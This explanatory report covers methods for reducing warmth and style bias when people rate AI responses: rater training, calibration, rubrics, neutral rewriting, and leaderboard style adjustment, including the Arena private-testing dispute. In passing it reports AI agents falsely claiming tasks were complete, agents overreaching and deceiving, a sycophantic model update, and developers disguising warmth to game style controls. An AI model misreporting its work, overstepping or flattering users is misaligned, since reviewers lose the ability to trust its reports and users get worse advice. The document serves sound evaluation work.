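Frame-of-reference training teaches raters what good and bad work looks like. Experts score a set of examples in advance. The trainer explains each quality being rated and describes what earns a high, middling or low score. Raters then score an example on their own, compare their scores with the experts' and discuss the reasons for any differences. They repeat this with more examples.

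The two main meta-analyses both found that frame-of-reference training makes raters more accurate. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) analysed 29 studies of rater training, and *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the part on frame-of-reference training with over four times as many studies. The effect on accuracy was 0.83 standard deviations in the first analysis and 0.50 in the second, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater would be more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters on the first estimate and 69% on the second. The second estimate is probably closer to the truth because it draws on far more evidence.

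The case for adding error training is less clear. Raczynski reports that in the published version of Pulakos's experiment, raters who had only frame-of-reference training were more accurate than those who had both kinds. However, Rosales Sánchez and colleagues found that ratings of how well employees did their assigned tasks came closest to the experts' ratings after a programme that combined both kinds with training in careful observation. Each group had only 15 to 19 students, so this is weak evidence for combining all three.

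The same study shows why a training experiment needs an untrained group. The researchers tested people's recall of events in a short film three times: before training, just after it and a month later. Scores rose from each test to the next, whichever training people had received. An evaluator who tests raters only before and after a session could easily credit the session with an improvement that came from practice.

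### Steps that raters must complete

A rater can understand the standard and still skip the checking. To prevent this, the rating form can hide the score box until the rater has finished certain steps. For the missed-dose question, the rater might have to copy out the sentence containing the advice, find the matching line in the leaflet, and mark the advice as right, wrong or incomplete.

The nearest equivalent in job appraisal is behavioural observation training, which teaches raters to record what someone did before judging it. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues cite an effect of 0.77 on rating accuracy from the 1994 meta-analysis, but add that few studies have tested this training and that one gave inconclusive results. *Teaching raters to see*, an article for medical educators, includes practice in separating what raters observe from what they infer. In response B, a rater can observe the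 words "I really care about you getting this right", but would be inferring that the writer checked the leaflet. The advice to take two doses suggests that this inference is false.

Asking raters for written reasons is a milder requirement. Bharadwaj and colleagues told raters they would reject submissions without detailed justifications. This may help explain why the raters showed no clear preference for sycophantic answers, but all of them received the same instructions, so the study can't show whether the requirement helped. The researchers also told raters to pay close attention to formatting. An evaluator who wants to exclude manner should leave that instruction out.

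Paying people for good work may not be enough to make them check AI suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels suggested by an AI system, and a bonus for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

### How far the results carry over

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained or instructed raters of AI responses and then measured how much tone, confidence or sycophancy still swayed them. Evaluators therefore have to rely on results from other fields, such as job appraisal, which differs from rating AI responses in at least two ways.

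Part of the benefit of taking notes probably comes from better recall, because someone who watches a half-hour video has to remember it. Raters of text can reread it, so they have less to gain from notes. The people in these experiments also usually practise on one kind of job and then rate the same kind, whereas chatbot users ask about many subjects. Practising on the missed-dose example can teach raters how serious an omission is, but they still need the right leaflet to know the rule for a different medicine.

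Scoring essays is closer to rating AI responses. Raczynski randomly assigned 66 raters to frame-of-reference training, either at their own pace or in a group, and then had them all score the same 50 essays. The two formats worked equally well, so an evaluator can probably let people train on their own. All the raters had training and earlier experience, though, so the comparison doesn't show how much either format helped. Raczynski also describes an earlier study by Weigle, in which 16 essay raters became more consistent after training, but some remained stricter than others.

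Results from medical education are discouraging. Vergis and colleagues found 14 studies that trained doctors to assess trainees, and 10 of them showed no effect. Many were small (one had only eight surgeons), so they could have missed a real improvement. In one of the four successful studies, a one-hour session made doctors more accurate when they used a checklist.

Clark and colleagues (2021) also had little success when they tried three quick ways of training people to distinguish GPT-3's writing from human writing. Untrained people did no better than chance. Training raised accuracy to 55% at most, and the improvement across three kinds of text was not significant. The result suggests that brief training may do little when the text has no clear sign to look for, although spotting AI writing is a different skill from judging advice.

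These results make 0.50 an optimistic guess for the effect of frame-of-reference training on the accuracy of people who rate AI responses. They don't show how much warmth bias the training would remove.

### Calibration on borderline cases

Medical evaluators often use a short form of frame-of-reference training called calibration, in which raters agree on how to score difficult cases before they start. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots the same 22 questions about blood-vessel disease and surgery in May 2026. Before scoring the 110 responses, two vascular surgeons reviewed the definitions, the description of each score, the relevant guidelines and a set of borderline examples that were left out of the results.

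Those examples included generic safety disclaimers, incomplete lists of warning signs, overly general advice about medicines, and responses that told the patient to consult a clinician without answering the question. For a missed dose, that last kind of response would be "Ask your pharmacist." Raters could reasonably disagree about this response, since one might call it perfectly safe and another might call it useless to someone who has to decide tonight. They therefore need a rule before they see which chatbot's responses it affects.

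The surgeons agreed closely, with agreement scores of 0.83 to 0.94 on the four established instruments, where 1 is perfect agreement. This doesn't show that calibration worked, because there was no uncalibrated pair for comparison. Zhong and colleagues also had an anaesthetist score 25 of the responses without seeing the surgeons' scores, a sensible check for mistakes the two surgeons shared. On the measure of agreement with guidelines, 107 of the 110 responses received the maximum score, so that measure could hardly have shown whether tone affected the judgments.

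### A one-hour session

Training sessions vary widely in length. *Enhancing Team Strategies and Tools to Enhance Performance and Patient Safety Performance* describes a session for 12 hospital staff, with 10 minutes on rating errors, 40 on the qualities to be rated and 60 on frame-of-reference discussion. An hour may be enough to train people to rate advice on a single quality.

| Minutes | Activity |
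|---|---|
| 0–5 | The trainer explains what the score means and reads through the leaflet. |
| 5–10 | The trainer warns that friendliness can push a score either way and demonstrates the steps for checking a claim. |
| 10–35 | Raters score six practice responses one at a time. After each, they see the agreed score and discuss any difference. |
| 35–55 | Raters score 20 new responses alone, without feedback. |
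| 55–60 | Raters see their results and ask questions. |

The score in this example measures only the advice. A 4 means the advice is right and sufficient, a 3 that it is right but leaves out a necessary step, a 2 that it is harmless but does not answer the question, and a 1 that following it could cause harm. The practice responses are all replies to the missed-dose question.

| Practice response | Agreed score | What the trainer explains |
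|---|---|---|
| No. Skip it and take the next dose at the usual time. | 4 | Curt wording costs nothing. |
| I'm so sorry, that's easily done, and I really care about you getting this right. Yes, take two tonight and you'll be back on track. | 1 | The leaflet forbids doubling, and sympathy doesn't make up for it. |
| I'm sorry, what a stressful morning! No, skip it and take the next dose at the usual time. I hope your day gets easier. | 4 | The advice matches the first response, so the score does too. |
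| Ask your pharmacist. | 2 | The user still doesn't know what to do tonight. |
| Oh no, that happens to everyone! Skip the one you missed. | 3 | It omits when to take the next dose. |
| Yes. Take two tonight and you'll be back on track. | 1 | A businesslike tone does not make the advice any safer. |

The first and third responses are a matched pair, as are the second and last. The trainer should reveal each pair after raters have scored both versions, so that anyone who scored them differently can see how tone affected their ratings. Half the responses are warm and half are plain. Each half includes good and bad advice, because if all the warm responses were wrong, raters would learn to treat warmth as a sign of error.

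The 20 test responses should answer 20 other questions, each with an extract from the relevant leaflet. Two experts score the responses separately beforehand, and any response they disagree on is better used for practice. Ten of the test responses are warm and correct or plain and wrong, so a rater who likes warmth would tend to score them correctly anyway. The other ten are warm and wrong or plain and correct, so the same rater would tend to score them incorrectly.

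A reasonable pass mark is 16 exact matches out of 20. A rater who is right 90% of the time would fail about 4% of the time, and one who is right 60% of the time would pass about 5% of the time. With ten responses and a pass mark of eight, the weaker rater would pass one time in six. A rater who passes with four mistakes should still practise more before starting if all four are on the ten responses where warmth misleads, because chance alone would produce that pattern only about 4% of the time. If all four are on the other ten, the rater may be penalizing warmth.

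Some raters will not pass training. In *Development and Evaluation of a Component Level Implementation Fidelity Rating System*, a study of therapy sessions, trainees had to rate at least six sessions and reach an average agreement above 0.70 with a lead rater before they could work alone. One trainee never met this requirement, and the researchers used none of her ratings.

### Overcorrection and drift

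Raters can pass the test and change afterwards. Some will overcorrect, as the AI judges did when Ji and colleagues warned them about style, and treat any kindness in a response as an attempt to win them over. Others will return to their old habits. Evaluators can detect both problems by hiding matched pairs and planted-error pairs among the ordinary work. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), 2 of each annotator's 12 items were shared calibration items. Evaluators can use shared items to find disagreement between raters, but they need items with known answers to detect when all the raters have shifted in the same direction.

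In this invented example, raters judge hidden pairs before training and twice afterwards. The warm response is correct in half of the pairs with a planted error, and the plain response is correct in the other half.

| | Warm version wins matched pair | Correct response wins when warm | Correct response wins when plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64% | 84% | 63% |
| First week after | 43% | 73% | 83% |
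| Sixth week after | 59% | 82% | 70% |

The raters penalize kindness in the first week and favour it again by the sixth, though less than they did at the start. Overall accuracy rises from about 74% to 78% and then settles at 76%, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would think the training had simply worked.

If raters start marking down correct responses for being warm, repeating the warning about tone would make this worse. It is better to show them some of those responses and ask them to find the fault in the advice. When they can't, the agreed score is easier to accept. Bad examples at the start may not do lasting damage. In *Bias in the Loop*, people who first saw three AI errors were only slightly more likely to change correct labels, and the difference may have been chance. Their attitudes toward AI mattered more, as those who liked it left more of its mistakes uncorrected.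 A group average can therefore hide some raters who trust friendly responses too much and others who trust them too little.

It is uncertain how quickly the effects of training fade. In *Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior*, Latham, Wexley and Pursell gave 60 managers a workshop, a group discussion or no training. Six months later, the trained managers still made fewer rating errors than the untrained ones, though the study did not compare their scores with experts'. In one study that Vergis and colleagues reviewed, a four-day workshop improved agreement between doctors for eight months, but the effects of a one-hour session may not last as long. To guard against drift, researchers in *Therapeutic adherence and competence scales for Developmentally Adapted Cognitive Processing Therapy* compared two raters' scores on every fifth video and discussed the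 differences, without changing the scores afterwards.

Hidden matched pairs can show when raters need a refresher, but only if there are enough of them. If thirty raters each judge two pairs a week, their 60 judgments give an estimate of the warm version's win rate that is accurate only to within about 13 percentage points. After four weeks the margin is about 6 points, which is small enough to detect a return to 59% but not a rise from 50% to 53%.

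## Choosing and combining the methods in one evaluation

The four methods act at different points and fail in different ways, so an evaluator can use one or combine several. In the table, a dagger (†) marks claims based on experiments with people. The other claims are inferences from how the method works, from non-randomized votes, or from tests on AI models.

| | Neutral rewriting | Rubric | Style adjustment | Rater training |
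|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before rating | During rating | After rating | Before rating |
| Main cost | Checking that the advice survived | Expert time to write criteria, then several judgments per response | Labelling tone | About an hour per rater, plus examples scored by experts |
| Warmth bias it can reach | Sympathy and persona in the wording, but not the appeal of approval† | A general impression that raises substance scores | The average advantage of the features measured | Uncertain, and a warning alone may do nothing† |
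| Signal it may lose | Doubt, urgency and conditions | Merits and faults missing from the list | Credit for better advice that comes with warmth | Accuracy, if raters learn only to avoid halo† |
| Check that shows failure | Claims differ before and after, or raters miss more planted errors | Raters tick a substance criterion more often for the warm version of a matched pair | Expert scores agree better with the raw ranking | The warm version wins clearly more or less than half of hidden matched pairs |

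The experiments on warnings and training come mostly from job appraisal, so even a dagger indicates only weak support when the raters are judging chatbots. The row on lost signal has no percentages because no study appears to have measured that loss in people rating AI responses.

Adjusting for tone with a regression is mostly wasted effort once a rewriter has removed the tone, so the regression should be applied to votes for the original responses. Rubrics and training combine well because both need an expert to decide in advance what a good answer contains.

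### Four purposes

A factual leaderboard should neutralize sympathy, persona and decorative formatting, and score what remains against criteria written from a reliable source. It must leave doubt, conditions and refusals visible. Users are the right judges of manner here. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI lets users control ChatGPT’s enthusiasm and emoji use* (2025), people can now turn ChatGPT's warmth and emoji up or down. A leaderboard's manner score therefore applies only to the default setting.

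Preference data for training needs more care, because the model will learn whatever the raters reward. Raters can judge neutral rewrites, but the developer should attach their choices to the original responses, because a reward model that has seen only neutral text has no basis for scoring a warm response. Adding pairs that differ only in warmth, labelled as ties, would teach it not to reward warmth alone. The rewrites must keep any approval of the user so that raters can mark it down when it isn't deserved.

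Users' reactions can be a poor guide to a model's manner. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable. *Alibaba outdoes itself with latest open models*, a news roundup, reports that a new training signal based on user feedback probably made the problem worse. The update had done well in offline evaluations and limited tests with users, but expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Expert testers should judge manner separately from the people who rate substance, and should be able to stop a release.

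When an AI agent reports on its own work, the main risk is that the reviewer will believe a false report. Suppose an agent has updated a clinic's medication reminders and writes, "All done! Everything's tested and working beautifully." The evaluator can remove the cheerful tone but has to keep the claims that the work is finished and tested, and show them to the reviewer alongside the agent's log and the actual state of the files. In *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in which twenty researchers tried out AI agents, several agents reported that tasks were complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception.

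Reviewers should therefore read the log before the report. A short form helps them record their judgments. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used an AI judge to mark whether each session contained a given misbehaviour, whether that was hard to decide, and whether the misbehaviour was severe. Human reviewers could answer the same three questions. Afterwards, the engineers who rely on such reports can judge the writing, but only for clarity.

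An emotional-support product is the exception, because its tone is part of what it provides. The evaluator should hide the product's name but leave the wording alone. Raters need to see the whole conversation, since a kind reply can come at the wrong moment. People similar to the intended users can say whether they felt heard, and trained listeners can score specific behaviours such as dismissing emotions. Clinicians should separately check for approval of harmful plans, using the original text because AI rewriters sometimes make a crisis sound milder.

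### A plan for 600 comparisons

All the figures in this example are invented. A health service wants to know which of two chatbots gives safer advice about medicines. Chatbot W is usually warm, and chatbot P is usually plain. The service collects both chatbots' answers to 300 questions and has a third model rewrite all 600 answers neutrally. Raters compare the two original answers to each question, and also the two rewrites, which makes 600 comparisons. The budget is $6,000.

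| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Making and checking test pairs | 200 matched and 200 planted-error pairs, 40 hours at $20 | $800 |
| Training raters | 20 raters for an hour at $20 | $400 |
| Pilot judgments | 400 pairs in two versions at $1 | $800 |
| Main comparisons | 600 at $2 | $1,200 |
| Expert checks of rewrites | 150 flagged or sampled answers at $5 | $750 |
| Rubrics | 60 written at $10, then 360 scores at $1 | $960 |
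| Tone labels and regression | 4 hours at $60 | $240 |
| Reserve for disagreements | 85 questions read by a pharmacist at $10 | $850 |

The test pairs and pilot cost more than the main comparisons, but without them the service could not tell whether rewriting helps. Raters complete their training before the pilot, so that it measures them as they will work in the main comparisons. Different raters judge the original and rewritten versions of each pilot pair.

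Before the pilot, the service decides to go ahead with rewriting only if the warm version wins at least 55% of the unrewritten matched pairs and rewriting lowers the share of correct choices by no more than 5 points. As in the earlier example, rewriting lowers the warm version's win rate from 64% to 54% and correct choices from 75% to 71%. These results meet both conditions, but a pilot this small can rule out only severe damage, since the true fall in correct choices could be as large as 13 points.

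In the main evaluation, software picks two raters at random for each question. One sees the original answers and the other sees the rewrites, and both are asked, "Which response gives safer advice?" For 60 randomly chosen questions, a pharmacist writes a rubric, and three other raters apply it to the original answers so that the rewriter's mistakes can't affect the scores. An analyst then fits a regression, with a term for warmth, to the votes on the originals. The service has already set four rules.

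1. The rewrites decide which model is safer, and only if the 95% interval for the win rate excludes 50%.
2. If the rubric clearly favours the other model, the service declares no winner and publishes both results.
3. The regression can't overturn the rewrites. If it differs from them by more than 10 points, the analyst looks for the cause before publication.
4. If the original and rewritten win rates differ by more than 5 points, pharmacists read a random sample of the questions on which the two raters disagreed.

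| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| W's wins on originals | 58% (174 of 300) | 52 to 64 |
| W's wins on rewrites | 47% (141 of 300) | 41 to 53 |
| Gap | 11 points | 4 to 18 |
| Rubric substance score, W minus P | −0.05 | −0.11 to 0.01 |
| W's wins at equal warmth, from the regression | 51% | 43 to 60 |

Neither model wins under the first rule. The rubric result favors P, but not clearly, and the regression result is within 4 points of the result from the rewrites. Only the fourth rule applies. The two raters chose different models on 123 questions. W's original response won and its rewrite lost on 78 of these, and the reverse happened on the other 45.

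The reserve pays for pharmacists to read 85 of the 123, 54 of the first kind and 31 of the second. They find that the rewriter changed something important in 6 of the 54 and 3 of the 31. Even if every such change decided the vote, lost advice would explain only about 4 of the 33 wins that W lost through rewriting. Reading only the questions where W did worse would have made the rewriter seem more unfair to W than it was.

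The service can report that raters preferred W's original answers and that it found no difference in safety, though 300 rewritten comparisons were too few to detect a difference of a few points.

### Publishing both results

The service should publish both figures, so that readers can decide whether manner matters for their purpose. If it published only the 58%, readers would probably conclude that W is safer. If it published only the 47%, a clinic that wants a chatbot its patients will like would miss a relevant fact.

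Adjusted rankings are not automatically more accurate. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French votes from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. Adjusting for formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten ranks. One fell 48 places and another rose 43.

They then compared the rankings with seven tests of ability that don't depend on votes. The rank correlation with the broadest test, the Epoch Capabilities Index, was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven tests. No drop was statistically significant, and each test covered only 10 to 38 of the models, so the adjustment may not have made the ranking worse, but there is no sign that it improved it.

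The choice of ranking can still decide which model comes first. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 was 47th in the raw ranking and 1st in the default ranking, which applies style control. Mistral Medium 2508 went from 2nd in the raw ranking to 28th with style control. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend showing the two rankings side by side. They interpret the gap between a model's two ranks as a measure of how much its position depends on the features in the regression, not as proof that its raw rank was inflated.

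The gap in the 600-comparison plan supports a stronger conclusion because raters were randomly assigned to versions. It estimates how rewriting changed W's win rate, including the effects of any tidying or lost advice. A gap near zero would be harder to interpret, because raters might be indifferent to tone or the rewriter might have left the tone in. That uncertainty is another reason to run the pilot.

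Each ranking also needs a margin of error, because readers can otherwise mistake noise for an effect of style. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) cites research in which dropping a tiny fraction of the votes changed which models ranked highest. Arena now shows a range of plausible ranks beside each model's position.

### When developers train for the adjusted score

Developers who want a high rank will adapt to whatever the leaderboard adjusts for. If it adjusts for length, headers, lists and bold type, adding more of them no longer raises a model's rank, but friendliness still does. If it then adjusts for warmth, a developer can look for ways to sound warm that the classifier misses. For example, a model could replace "I'm so sorry" with "People who track their doses this carefully rarely go wrong." In the earlier regression example, a warm answer had a 62% chance of beating a plain one. A model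 whose warmth went unlabelled would keep that whole advantage, about 85 Elo points.

An adjustment that overcorrects creates the opposite incentive, which is to make the model curt. With the earlier figures of 0.49 for the adjustment and 0.16 for raters' real preference, a developer could gain about 57 Elo points this way without improving the model's advice.

Nobody can list in advance every feature that might sway raters. Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more variety in vocabulary went with 17% higher odds of winning, even with length and formatting in the regression, so adjusting for those two alone would leave that advantage in place. (Varied vocabulary may also reflect more specific content.) Training can amplify even smaller details. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) found that features controlling punctuation, such as em dashes, were among those that preference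 training strengthened most in a small language model. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) observes that researchers find and correct exploited features one at a time, so corrections tend to arrive after models have already changed.

An evaluator can slow this down by making new matched pairs with a different rewriter each round and by having experts score the substance of a random sample. If a model's adjusted score rises while its expert scores stay the same, someone should read its answers to see what changed.

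### The dispute over private testing on Arena

Developers can also exploit a leaderboard by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 2 million Arena comparisons and identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Developers could withhold the scores of versions they didn't release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

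When several versions of a model get noisy scores, the best score is too high on average, even if the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the noise by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. In their simulations, choosing the best version raised the score substantially, although the paper puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

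Arena disputed much of this in its published reply. It said the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation. It put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It also said the identical models' scores differed by no more than would be expected by chance, which the paper's overlapping intervals support.

The estimates differ partly because Arena's includes only luck, while the simulation by Singh and colleagues also lets the versions differ in how much voters like them. The simulation's result depends on how large those differences are. Against equally strong opponents, a score based on 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 11 Elo points, so the best of 27 identical versions would score about 22 points too high on average. With 3,000 votes each, the best of 50 would score about 14 points too high, close to Arena's figure.

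They also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew the option existed. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. The two sides disagree about the value of Arena's data as well. Singh and colleagues found that training on it improved results on a related test, ArenaHard, by up to 112%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes.

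Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions of a model and receive the results privately, so the practice itself is not in dispute. The policy doesn't require them to publish the scores of versions they never release. A released model's score is preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

Collecting new votes corrects for luck but not for style. If a developer picks the version that voters find most charming, later voters will probably like it too, and its high score will last. Llama 4 shows how far a version tuned for voters can differ from the one people get. Arena described the Maverick version that Meta tested as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Style control moved it only from 2nd to 5th (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*). The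 public version reportedly came 32nd (Tech Edition, *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*). The two versions may have differed in quality as well as style, so the gap between their ranks doesn't measure how much of the effect of style the control missed.

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score and to limit developers to perhaps three private versions at a time. In a smaller evaluation, the organizer can require each developer to name one version before the first vote.
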